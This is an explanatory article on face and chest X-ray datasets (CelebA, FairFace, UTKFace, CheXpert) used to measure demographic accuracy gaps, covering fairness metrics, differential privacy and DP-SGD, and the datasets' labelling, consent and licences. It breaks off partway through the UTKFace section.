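# CelebA, FairFace, UTKFace and CheXpert: image datasets used to measure demographic gaps, with and without private training

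## Accuracy gaps between groups and privacy-preserving training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "smiling" for a photograph of a face or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) for a chest X-ray. Developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures and then usually judge it by its overall accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. A classifier with 95% accuracy overall might reach 97% on lighter-skinned faces and only 85% on darker-skinned ones, and nobody would know without measuring accuracy separately for each group.

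To measure accuracy separately for each group, researchers need images labeled with information about the people in them. They often use four public datasets. CelebA, FairFace and UTKFace contain photographs of faces, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

Researchers also use these datasets to study privacy. A trained classifier can retain information about its training images, and attackers have recovered face images from a facial recognition system. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) adapted differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) to deep neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. DP-SGD limits how much any one image can influence the trained model, and it usually lowers accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that groups with few training examples lose much more accuracy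 than others. But Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained private chest X-ray classifiers whose accuracy gaps between groups were no larger than those of non-private ones. The two teams used different models, data and measures.

### Auditing a model group by group

A group audit runs a trained model on a test set of pictures that were not used in training. Each picture has a target label, which is what the model should predict ("smiling"), and a group label, which is the demographic group recorded for the picture ("Female", "60 to 80"). The auditor then computes the model's performance within each group.

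An audit uses three columns of data: the prediction, the target label and the group label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call measures of this kind "oblivious" because they don't depend on what is in the picture or how the model works. They also prove that two situations most people would judge very differently can produce identical columns, so that no oblivious measure can distinguish them. An audit can therefore establish that a gap exists and how large it is, but finding the cause requires other evidence. People or programs also assigned the target and group labels, sometimes wrongly.

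Measured accuracy gaps are noisier when groups are small. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) audited chest X-ray classifiers in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. One of their datasets had only 37 test images labelled "no finding" from patients over 80, so a single changed prediction would move that group's rate by almost three percentage points. The researchers left out groups of 15 or fewer and averaged their results over five models trained from different random starting points.

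### Which gap?

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, which is the share of correct predictions in one group minus the share in another group or among everyone. It is easy to interpret, but it combines false positives and false negatives, which may matter very differently.

Many classifiers return a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often evaluate them using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. An AUC gap is a difference in AUC between groups, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Berrada and colleagues subtract a group's AUC from that of the whole population, while Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, subtract one group's AUC from the other's.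 The two methods give different numbers for the same model.

The AUC also leaves out the threshold, the score above which a clinic would act. Two groups can have equal AUCs while a shared threshold misses far more sick people in one of them.

Three further measures look at yes-or-no predictions:

- Demographic parity holds when the model predicts "positive" equally often in every group, whatever the truth is.
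- Equal opportunity holds when, among people who really are positive, the model finds the same share in every group.
- Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and, in addition, the same rate of false alarms in every group.

For each metric, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. Equalized odds has two such differences, and Demelius and colleagues report the larger one.

Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity, and for diagnosis their objections seem right. A model could satisfy it by picking the correct people in one group and random people in the other, as long as it picks the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier when the groups' true rates differ. Few patients under 20 in the chest X-ray collections are sick, so a classifier that flagged them as often as 70-year-olds would have to be wrong about many of them. Equalized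 odds, by contrast, always permits a perfect classifier.

The underdiagnosis rate, a metric used in medicine, is the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compute it as the false-positive rate of the label "no finding", where a "positive" is a healthy patient. They chose it with triage in mind. If software sorts the queue, a sick patient it marks as healthy waits longer, whereas a patient with the wrong disease label still sees a doctor who may catch the mistake.

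They also compare how often the model labels sick patients healthy with how often it labels healthy patients sick. If both errors are more common in one group, the model may simply be less accurate for that group. If the first is more common and the second less common, the model favors the "healthy" label more for that group than for others.

Whether private training widens a gap between groups can depend on how the gap is measured. In a test on census income data, Demelius and colleagues found that private training widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUC gap. The choice of measure also depends on the task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared plain accuracy rather than equal opportunity because they considered none of the outcomes they predicted, such as a person's age, to be an advantage to anybody.

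### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one record is present in one and absent from the other. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it; here M is an entire training run and its output is a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

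Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose S contains all the models that would let some attacker conclude that a particular woman's X-ray was in the training set. The formula guarantees that including her X-ray multiplies the probability of producing a model in S by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. At an ε (epsilon) of 0, the data have no effect on the output, so the model is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. The guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and any outside knowledge.

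Researchers set the allowance δ (delta) below one over the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with a δ of about that size.

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, rates privacy protection as strong for an ε of up to 1 and reasonable for many applications for an ε of up to 10. Above 10, it does not treat the formal guarantee by itself as evidence that the data are anonymous.

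ε also limits membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of the people outside the training set can correctly identify at most about 27% of those in it. At ε = 8, the limit is above 99.9%, so the guarantee offers practically no protection against this attack.

This seems worrying because many experiments use ε = 8, but the calculation assumes an attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two possibilities. Berrada and colleagues consider a milder case, in which the attacker must pick the right record from a set of equally likely candidates. At ε = 8, an attacker facing more than about 18 candidates can't count on being right even half the time.

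A single (ε, δ) pair also understates the privacy that DP-SGD provides. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) analysed one realistic training run using both a single pair and the full privacy analysis. If an attacker wrongly flags 10% of non-members as members, the pair only guarantees that the attacker catches at most 99.95% of members, while the full analysis lowers that limit to 61%. The researchers also note that epsilons computed at different deltas are not comparable. For example, a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This complicates comparisons between experiments, because experimenters choose δ to suit the size of the dataset.

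DP limits what the finished model reveals, but it does not address other privacy concerns, such as who handles the images during training or whether anyone agreed to their use.

### One step of DP-SGD

At each step of ordinary training, the program computes a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient contains one number per model parameter and gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to reduce the model's errors. The program then moves the parameters a little in that direction. DP-SGD alters the gradient before this update.

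1. The program draws a random batch, in which every example has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the batch's combined gradient, so this step makes private training slower.
3. It clips each gradient to a fixed maximum length C, the clipping bound. A gradient g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, and one of length 12 shrinks to a twelfth of its size while keeping its direction.
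4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size. The noise has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise level that the developer chooses.
5. It moves the parameters along this noisy average.

Clipping ensures that no example can shift the sum by more than C, so noise proportional to C is enough to obscure any one example's presence. Without clipping, one example's influence would be unbounded, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

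The noise can be larger than the sum of gradients it is added to. In one experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network of 431,000 parameters with batches of 256, C = 1 and σ = 0.8. The sum of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256, while the noise, spread over all 431,000 parameters, has a length of about 525. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out over thousands of steps, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in much the same direction.

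Each training step reveals a little more about the data, and a procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the total. According to a rule of thumb from Berrada and colleagues, ε grows with the batch's share of the dataset and with the square root of the number of steps, and falls as σ rises. Taking four times as many steps therefore roughly doubles ε, while doubling the dataset at the same batch size roughly halves it.

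The total ε depends on the accounting method as well as on the training. For a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and batches of 1% of the data, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 1.26 with their tighter method, while the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34. A large ε in an old paper may therefore partly reflect loose accounting.

Private training can greatly reduce accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a network that reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with ordinary training and 32.4% with DP-SGD at ε = 8. Developers can avoid most of that loss by first training the model on a huge public dataset and using DP-SGD only for the final training on the sensitive data, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the sensitive data.

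Private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its guidance on differential privacy that small groups stand out more and may need more noise to protect them. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal effects to clipping, imbalance in the data and differences in how strong each group's features are.

### One image or one person

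DP is defined in terms of "one record", and the choice of what counts as a record is called the privacy unit. Abadi and colleagues used one image with its label, and most later work on images does the same. This unit protects each person if everyone contributes a single image.

If a person contributes several images, the protection weakens. Suppose a patient has five X-rays and the guarantee is ε = 2 per image, with δ = 0. Removing the patient means removing the images one at a time, and each removal can change the odds by a factor of up to e². Five removals can change them by up to e¹⁰, so the patient's own ε may be as high as 10. An ε of 2 is well inside the "reasonable" tier proposed by Ponomareva and colleagues, while 10 is at its edge. Their tiers assume that the unit is a person, or that each person supplies at most one example.

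Developers can instead choose the person as the unit of privacy. The program then combines the gradients from all of one person's images before clipping, so that C bounds the person's whole contribution. The accountant now counts people rather than images, and fewer records mean a larger ε for the same noise. The face experiments mostly do not address this choice. It is harder to ignore with CheXpert, which has more than three images per patient on average.

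### The change in the gap

An accuracy gap between groups in a privately trained model does not show that privacy caused it, because a comparable model trained without privacy may have the same gap. The relevant measure is the private model's gap minus the non-private model's gap.

| Training | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Accuracy gap | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 96% | 92% | 4 points | |
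| With privacy | 90% | 80% | 10 points | +6 points |
| With much stricter privacy | 56% | 55% | 1 point | −3 points |

In the second row, the gap grew from 4 points to 10. This 6-point increase equals the difference between group A's 6-point loss and group B's 12-point loss.

Whether private training has made the error rates less equal here depends partly on the measure. Group A's error rate rose from 4% to 10% and group B's from 8% to 20%, so the difference between them grew from 4 to 10 percentage points, while the ratio stayed at two to one. Most studies of private training report differences. Whichever measure is used, patients in group B face 12 more errors per hundred than before.

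Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 to simulate a scarce group. Without private training, the model classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it classified 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s correctly. The gap grew from 2 points to 21, almost entirely because accuracy on the 8s fell.

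In the third row of the table, very strict privacy has produced a model that is barely better than a coin flip for everyone, and the gap has almost vanished. Demelius and colleagues point out this effect in earlier experiments, where tighter privacy guarantees seemed to improve fairness because the model became more random. In the extreme case, a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds perfectly, as Hardt and colleagues observe. A smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy for the worse-off group has held up, so the gap needs to appear next to each group's score.

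Even a useless model, such as one that labels every patient healthy, can show an accuracy gap between groups. If 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients are sick, this model is right for 90% of the young and 60% of the old, a gap of 30 points, although it treats all patients alike.

Whether two models are "comparable", as the definition requires, depends partly on their training settings. DP-SGD often works best with different settings from ordinary training, such as larger batches, so a private model trained with the ordinary model's settings may perform worse than it could. Training the same model twice also gives slightly different results, most visibly in small groups, so a change of a point or two from a single pair of models is weak evidence. Berrada and colleagues repeated their chest X-ray training 20 times for this reason.

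### Why the pictures are public

Researchers test privacy protection on public celebrity photographs because others can obtain the same data to check and compare results, whereas sensitive collections are hard to share. Abadi and colleagues chose their two test sets because they were public and had long served as benchmarks. Using public pictures in place of private ones assumes that a method which widens gaps on CelebA would do something similar on, for example, a company's store of customer photographs.

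In such experiments, ε is a test condition. A result at ε = 8 shows how a model behaves when trained with that much clipping and noise. The private training doesn't protect the people in the dataset, because their pictures have already been released.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, doubt that the substitution always works. They argue that benchmarks for private learning use "private" data no more sensitive than the public data used for pretraining, and often very similar to it, so good results may not carry over to data unlike anything on the open web, with medical records as their main example. They also object to treating everything online as free to use, since people who post something for one purpose may never have agreed to another. They suggest testing on sensitive data that their holders have released for research, such as hospital records. Of the four datasets,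 CheXpert comes closest to that.

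## CelebA: celebrity photographs with forty yes-or-no labels

CelebA (CelebFaces Attributes) is a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has forty yes-or-no labels, such as "Smiling", "Eyeglasses" and "Male", for a total of over eight million labels. Liu, Luo and colleagues at the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLAB) of the Chinese University of Hong Kong introduced it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). They wanted a program that could find a face in a cluttered photograph and describe it, rather than a way to study fairness, and they needed far more labelled faces than anyone had released.

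The photographs came from CelebFaces+, an earlier collection for training face recognition. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) gives its size as 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, gathered from the internet. CelebA has exactly the same counts, so it seems to be that whole collection with labels added.

Liu and colleagues put about 8,000 people in the training set, 1,000 in the validation set (used to choose a model's settings) and 1,000 in the test set. According to *ExMap* (2024), the sets contain 162,770, 19,867 and 19,962 pictures. No person appears in more than one set, so a model can't score well on the test by remembering that a particular actress is blond. Liu and colleagues' original system averaged 87% accuracy over the forty labels, with 98% on "Male", 81% on "Attractive" and 66% on "Oval Face".

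### Who assigned the labels

Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" annotated the images. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay on automated beauty contests that draws on emails with Ziwei Liu, reports that the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, and that the work took three months.

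The essay's estimate that each of the 50 labellers made about 50 decisions a minute, which would explain a lot of mistakes, looks too high. Eight million labels shared among 50 people is about 160,000 each, or fewer than four a minute over ninety eight-hour days. Fifty a minute would require about a dozen people to have labelled every picture, and nobody has documented that.

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that the original CelebA paper doesn't describe how the labellers worked or estimate their accuracy. It is unclear whether the labellers saw the whole photograph or only the cropped face that many models receive, which can leave out details such as a necklace. Wu and colleagues estimated error rates for twelve of the labels, ranging from under 1% to more than 50%.

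Most people would agree on some of the forty labels, such as black hair, but others, such as "Attractive" and "Big Nose", are matters of taste. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) flags "Double Chin" as potentially offensive.

### "Male" and "Young"

Audits of CelebA mostly use "Male" as the group label. About 42% of the pictures have the value "yes", and researchers read "no" as female. Nothing in the documentation suggests that anyone asked the celebrities, so the label records how a stranger in their twenties read a face. It is also assigned to each picture rather than each person. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures, and in 12 of them one copy is "Male" and the other is not. This makes "Male" the most consistent of the forty labels, but labellers who rely on the same cues will also agree about someone who would describe themselves differently.

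"Young" is harder to interpret because it has no stated age. A well-lit actor of 45 could be labeled either way, and people in their twenties may stop calling someone young at a lower age than others would. *Configurable Fairness* (2024) leaves the label out as ambiguous and treats gender as CelebA's only usable demographic label. *AIM-Fair* (2025) uses "Young" as a group in one experiment and as the target in another. About three-quarters of the duplicate pictures that Wu and colleagues examined are "Young", so the remaining group is fairly small and could mix people in their forties with people in their eighties. An accuracy gap on "Young" therefore can't be compared with a gap between age brackets such as "20 to 40" and "60 to 80".

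### No race label

CelebA does not record race. To estimate the racial makeup of datasets like it, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) had to label 3,000 random pictures from each. They found in *FairFace* that most face datasets skew White, especially those built from pictures of celebrities or politicians.

The CelebA label closest to race or skin tone is "Pale_Skin", but it is a poor substitute for either. Only about 5% of the duplicate pictures have it, and most of the celebrities are White. An audit using this label would therefore compare a few very pale people with a group that must include most of the White celebrities and everyone with dark skin.

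The label is also an imperfect measure of skin color. *TARA* (2020) compares it with the individual typology angle (ITA), a skin-tone score computed from the colors in the image. Pictures with and without the label tend to have different scores, but the scores overlap, possibly because bright lights make many celebrities look lighter than they are. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), editing faces to look more "pale" changed the hue of the skin as well as its lightness, so the effects of hue and lightness can't be separated. Even a perfect skin-tone score would not identify a person's race. Kärkkäinen and Joo found that ITA does not distinguish East Asian faces from White ones.

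Researchers who need skin tone in CelebA have to add it themselves. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, assigned a skin type by hand to one picture of each of the 10,177 people and copied that label to the person's other pictures. They trained a classifier to predict "Attractive", and its overall error rates were similar, about 18% for people with darker skin and 20% for people with lighter skin. But among people whom the labellers had called attractive, it missed 31% of those with darker skin and 19% of those with lighter skin.

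*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) uses a proprietary algorithm to estimate skin tone in 84,602 pictures of women, so the estimates can't be published. On average, women with darker skin are labeled "Attractive" less often, both in the original data and in the model's predictions. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would have no accuracy gap, but it would still reproduce the preferences of the people who made them.

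### Why fairness researchers use it

CelebA's labels are strongly correlated with one another, which makes it useful for studying models that take shortcuts. The usual example is blond hair. *ExMap* gives these counts for the training pictures:

| | Not blond | Blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not "Male" | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24% |
| "Male" | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2% |

A model trained to recognize blond hair can do well by looking for women. If it labeled every man "not blond", it would misclassify all 180 blond men in the test set, but its overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. Researchers therefore report accuracy for each combination of hair color and gender and focus on the lowest. *HSFM* (2026) still calls the task a standard benchmark. Other researchers pair "Male" with "Smiling" or, as in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy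 Trade-off* (2026), with "Attractive".

Studies of private training use the same pairs. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) uses hair color as the target and gender as the group. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) also trains privately on CelebA and reports that its largest group is 52 times the size of its smallest, which matches the table (71,629 to 1,387).

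The blond-hair results should be read with caution because the test set has only 180 pictures of blond men. These probably show far fewer than 180 different men, since the average celebrity appears about twenty times and all of a person's pictures are in the same part of the split. The results are therefore probably less certain than they would be with 180 pictures of different men.

A gap for blond men is also hard to attribute to gender. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that other features vary with hair color. About 46% of blond people in CelebA have wavy hair, against 29% of the rest, and short hair seems to be more common among people who aren't blond. A model could fail on blond men because it associates blond hair with long hair, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so an auditor can't use the labels to check.

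Two results "on CelebA" may come from different data. *HSFM* uses all the blond men in one experiment and cuts them to 100 in another, against 5,000 blond women. *AIM-Fair* draws a deliberately skewed sample of 20,000 pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also resamples the blond-hair task to fixed group sizes. Gaps measured on resampled data depend on the chosen mix, so they are a poor guide to the gap in the original collection.

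### Stand-in groups

Some experiments replace the demographic group with a stand-in group, which is defined by some other attribute. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment used scarce handwritten 8s, and experiments on CelebA usually use people wearing eyeglasses.

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, chose eyeglass wearers because the label is objective, the group is small and its faces are harder to classify. Demelius and colleagues use the same group, with "Male" as the target. The eyeglasses label is reliable by CelebA's standards. Two annotators who independently labelled 1,000 pictures for Wu and colleagues disagreed about it in only three. Experimenters who find a gap on eyeglass wearers can therefore be fairly sure that wrong group labels didn't cause it.

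Eyeglasses are a reasonable way to test whether private training can hurt a small group whose pictures look different. If accuracy falls more for eyeglass wearers than for everyone else, that is evidence that it can. That result wouldn't show that women, older people or Black people would lose a similar amount, because those groups differ from the majority in other ways and make up different shares of the data. Wearing eyeglasses also hasn't exposed people to the kind of discrimination that makes demographic gaps a concern.

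The eyeglasses label used as a stand-in is itself correlated with gender. Esipova and colleagues count 10,478 pictures of men with glasses and only 2,715 of women. Demelius and colleagues report that about 80% of eyeglass wearers are male, compared with 39% of everyone else. This matters a lot when the model's task is to predict "Male". Suppose strict privacy degraded the model until it always answered "not male", the more common answer overall. It would be right for 61% of people without glasses and 20% of people with them, a 41-point gap unrelated to how hard glasses make a face to read. A model that learned the shortcut "glasses mean male" would be right about 80% of eyeglass wearers but wrong about every woman among them. An auditor needs separate results for men and women with glasses to tell these cases apart.

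### Famous people, about twenty pictures each

Liu and colleagues note that professional photographers took the pictures. Kärkkäinen and Joo consider collections like this biased because actors may be more attractive than most people and professional photographs are better than ordinary ones. A gap measured on CelebA could therefore be larger or smaller on pictures from a phone or a security camera.

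CelebA also has about twenty pictures per person, which weakens any privacy guarantee that counts each image separately. A guarantee of ε = 1 per image could, in the worst case, mean ε = 20 for the person. Wu and colleagues found that some photographs are in the dataset twice, so even a single photograph can get less protection than the stated ε.

Using the person as the unit requires knowing which pictures show the same person. In June 2017, MMLAB added labels that identify the person in each picture, and it releases them on request, according to a copy of the dataset's documentation on DagsHub, a data-hosting site. These labels also contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues cite a cleaned version with 197,477 pictures of 9,996 people, but still found a few errors in it.

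### Consent and terms of use

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) lists CelebA among the face datasets whose makers did not obtain informed consent from the people pictured. Celebrities who pose for press photographers have not thereby agreed to have their facial features labeled in a dataset.

On its official download page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, MMLAB limits the dataset to non-commercial research and forbids users to redistribute it. MMLAB also states that it doesn't own the images, and it reserves the right to end anyone's access. The main terms seem stable, since an older copy of the page has the same non-commercial restriction. The later version adds face recognition to the list of suggested uses.

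Other sites list looser terms. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts one user-uploaded copy of *CelebA* under Apache 2.0, a license that allows commercial use, and another tagged "unlicense", which is meant for work whose owner gives up all rights. Neither uploader could grant rights that MMLAB doesn't claim to have, so researchers should go by the official terms. AIKosh, the Indian government's AI portal, also lists the dataset, in an entry dated January 2026 that gives the license only as "Other".

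Some comparable collections have gone offline, including Microsoft's database of about ten million celebrity pictures, but ITPro's *Microsoft's AI-powering database of celebrity faces has been taken down* reported that copies of it were still available on GitHub. *SynthFaces* (2026) offers computer-generated faces, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, as a replacement for scraped photographs. However, its generator was trained on features of real people's faces, and it comes with no formal privacy guarantee.

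## FairFace and UTKFace: faces labelled by race, gender and age

CelebA has no race labels, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether a model works worse for Black people than for White people. FairFace and UTKFace have race, gender and age labels for every picture. Crowd workers voted on FairFace's labels, while UTKFace's labels, including those for race, are credited to an age-estimation program and one human checker. Neither dataset's labels came from asking the people in the photographs.

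### Sampling FairFace country by country

Kärkkäinen and Joo, at UCLA, built FairFace to be a dataset of ordinary people in which White faces did not dominate. They ran a face detector over YFCC-100M, a huge public collection of Flickr photographs, and kept faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels. They avoided the usual shortcut of searching the web for phrases such as "Asian boy" because the results may be stereotypical faces or celebrities. They report 108,501 faces, including some from Twitter and online newspapers.

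Flickr users photograph a lot of White people, so a purely random draw would have reproduced the problem. Kärkkäinen and Joo corrected for this in stages:

1. They drew 7,125 faces at random, ignoring where the photographs came from, and had them labelled.
2. From those labels they estimated the racial mix of each country's photographs.
3. They adjusted how many images they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate.
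4. Once they had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped sampling there.

This worked fairly well, but it linked race to location. Because the later batches came from outside the US and Europe, a Black face in FairFace is less likely to be American or European than one drawn at random from Flickr. Photographs from different countries can also differ in lighting, backgrounds, clothing and cameras. Any of these differences might explain why a model does badly on Southeast Asian faces, and an auditor can't use the labels to tell, since Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists race, gender and age for each picture but no country.

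### Seven race groups, judged by eye

Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity, so a stranger might be able to judge race from a photograph, but not ethnicity. They started from the US Census Bureau's categories, which they list as White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They then separated Middle Eastern people from White people and split Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct.

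FairFace uses seven race categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. It dropped Pacific Islander and Native American because it had very few faces in either category, so an audit on FairFace can't show how a model treats those two groups.

The Latino group is the most debatable. Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that people often treat Latino as an ethnicity, but they count it as a race because annotators can judge it from facial appearance. However, in their own example, an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino, yet an annotator looking at a photograph would probably choose "East Asian".

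Their results also cast doubt on how visible the Latino category is. In the 2019 version of the paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo tested a FairFace-trained model on faces from Twitter, news media and protest photographs. It recognized about 25% of the faces that crowd workers had labelled Latino, compared with 93% of those they had labelled White. The model may be partly at fault, but after training on more than 13,000 Latino examples, it should have done better if the category were as visible as the taxonomy requires.

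### Why race and not skin color

Some earlier audits grouped faces by skin color, which a program can compute without human judgment. Kärkkäinen and Joo object that the measurement depends heavily on lighting. The best-known dataset of this type used official portraits of politicians taken under controlled lighting, unlike Flickr photographs. Skin color also varies a lot within each race group, and the same person can look lighter or darker at different times.

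The FairFace paper's main objection to using skin color in place of race is that race has many dimensions while skin color, measured as brightness, has one. The skin-tone score doesn't separate East Asian faces from White ones, so an audit by skin tone alone would miss any gap between those two groups.

FairFace's "Latino" and "Indian" labels each cover people with very light and very dark skin, so an average over either group can hide a model's failures on the darkest faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo concede that race labels depend on the annotators' subjective judgment, and they report accuracy by skin tone as well as by race. An auditor using FairFace can do the same, because the skin tone score is computed from the image alone.

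### Three workers and a majority vote

Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and labelled each face as follows:

1. Three workers each chose a race, a gender and an age group.
2. If at least two of them agreed, their answer became the label.
3. If all three gave different answers, three new workers labelled the face.
4. If the new workers didn't agree either, the face left the dataset.
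5. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on the resulting labels and ran it over the same pictures.
6. Where the model's prediction differed from the workers' label, they checked the label by hand.

The majority vote usually corrects one worker's mistake. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are right about 90% of the time. The vote can't correct mistakes that most workers share. If most of them mistake light-skinned Latino people for White, for example, those faces are labelled White, the model learns the same mistake, and the manual check skips them because the model and the workers agree.

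Discarding faces after two rounds of disagreement also changes who is in the data. The people most likely to be removed are those whose appearance doesn't fit one of the seven race categories, such as people with parents from two different groups. A model might do unusually badly on them, and an audit on FairFace would not reveal this. Kärkkäinen and Joo don't say how many faces they discarded this way.

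For gender, workers could choose only "Male" or "Female". Three votes between two options always produce a majority, so even a picture of a baby gets a label that looks certain. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested commercial gender classifiers on FairFace, they left out everyone under 20 because the pictures were often ambiguous. About a quarter of the faces in the training set are under 20, according to counts in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024). Anyone using FairFace to test gender classification should probably leave them out too.

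For age, the workers chose among nine bands: 0–2, 3–9, six ten-year bands from 10–19 to 60–69, and 70 or over. They guessed each person's age from a photograph. A label is wrong only when the guess falls in a different band from the true age, as when a 39-year-old looks 41.

### UTKFace: a collection that outgrew its paper

UTKFace contains over 20,000 faces with ages from 0 to 116. It comes from the University of Tennessee, where Zhifei Zhang, Yang Song and Hairong Qi needed faces of every age to build a program that makes a photographed face look older or younger.

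For *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) took a total of about 3,000 images at random from MORPH, which has 55,000 images of 13,000 people aged 16 to 77, and CACD, a collection of celebrity photographs. Both collections were short of newborns and very old people, so the researchers downloaded another 7,670 images from Bing and Google with search terms such as "baby", "teenager" and "15 years old".

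That makes 10,670 pictures, less than half the number in the version of UTKFace that researchers now use. The paper's age categories also stop at 80. The paper therefore describes an earlier or smaller collection, and nobody seems to have documented where the other 13,000 or so faces came from. Kärkkäinen and Joo list the sources of the full dataset as MORPH, CACD and the web, but don't give proportions.

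Each UTKFace image has its labels in its file name. AICIP, the Tennessee research group that released the dataset, gives the format on the download page: age in years, gender (0 for male, 1 for female), a race code from 0 to 4, and the date and time when the group collected the image. The race codes stand for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", which covers groups such as Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

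UTKFace's "Others" label is of little use for measuring gaps, because high accuracy on the group could hide poor accuracy on Middle Eastern faces, and an auditor can't use the label to separate them. *DBFed* (2023), a study of methods for reducing bias, says the group is too small and not properly labelled, and that it has random effects on experiments. Researchers also disagree about who is in it. Kärkkäinen and Joo's comparison of datasets counts Middle Eastern people in UTKFace's White group, whereas AICIP puts them under "Others".

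### Could an age estimator produce a race label?

AICIP states that it estimated the "ground truth" for age, gender and race with the DEX algorithm and that a human annotator double-checked the estimates. *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016) describes DEX, short for Deep EXpectation, as a system for estimating age.

DEX finds the face by running a face detector on the picture at many rotations and keeping the angle where the detector's confidence is highest. It crops the face with a 40% margin on each side and passes it to a neural network that returns a probability for each age from 0 to 100. The age estimate is the expected value, which is the average of those ages weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the network assigns a probability of 50% to age 20 and 50% to age 30, the estimate is 25.

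The network had already learned to recognize everyday objects in ImageNet when Rothe and colleagues trained it on IMDB-WIKI, their collection of 523,051 pictures of famous people from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia. They calculated each person's age from the date of birth and the year of the photograph. On the dataset's page, *IMDB-WIKI*, they say they can't vouch for these ages, partly because many pictures are stills from films that may have taken years to come out. After further training on faces whose ages other people had guessed, one version of DEX won a 2015 competition in guessing how old someone looks.

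Rothe and colleagues released models for real age, apparent age and gender, but none for race, and IMDB-WIKI has no race labels to train one on. The released version of DEX therefore can't have produced UTKFace's race labels.

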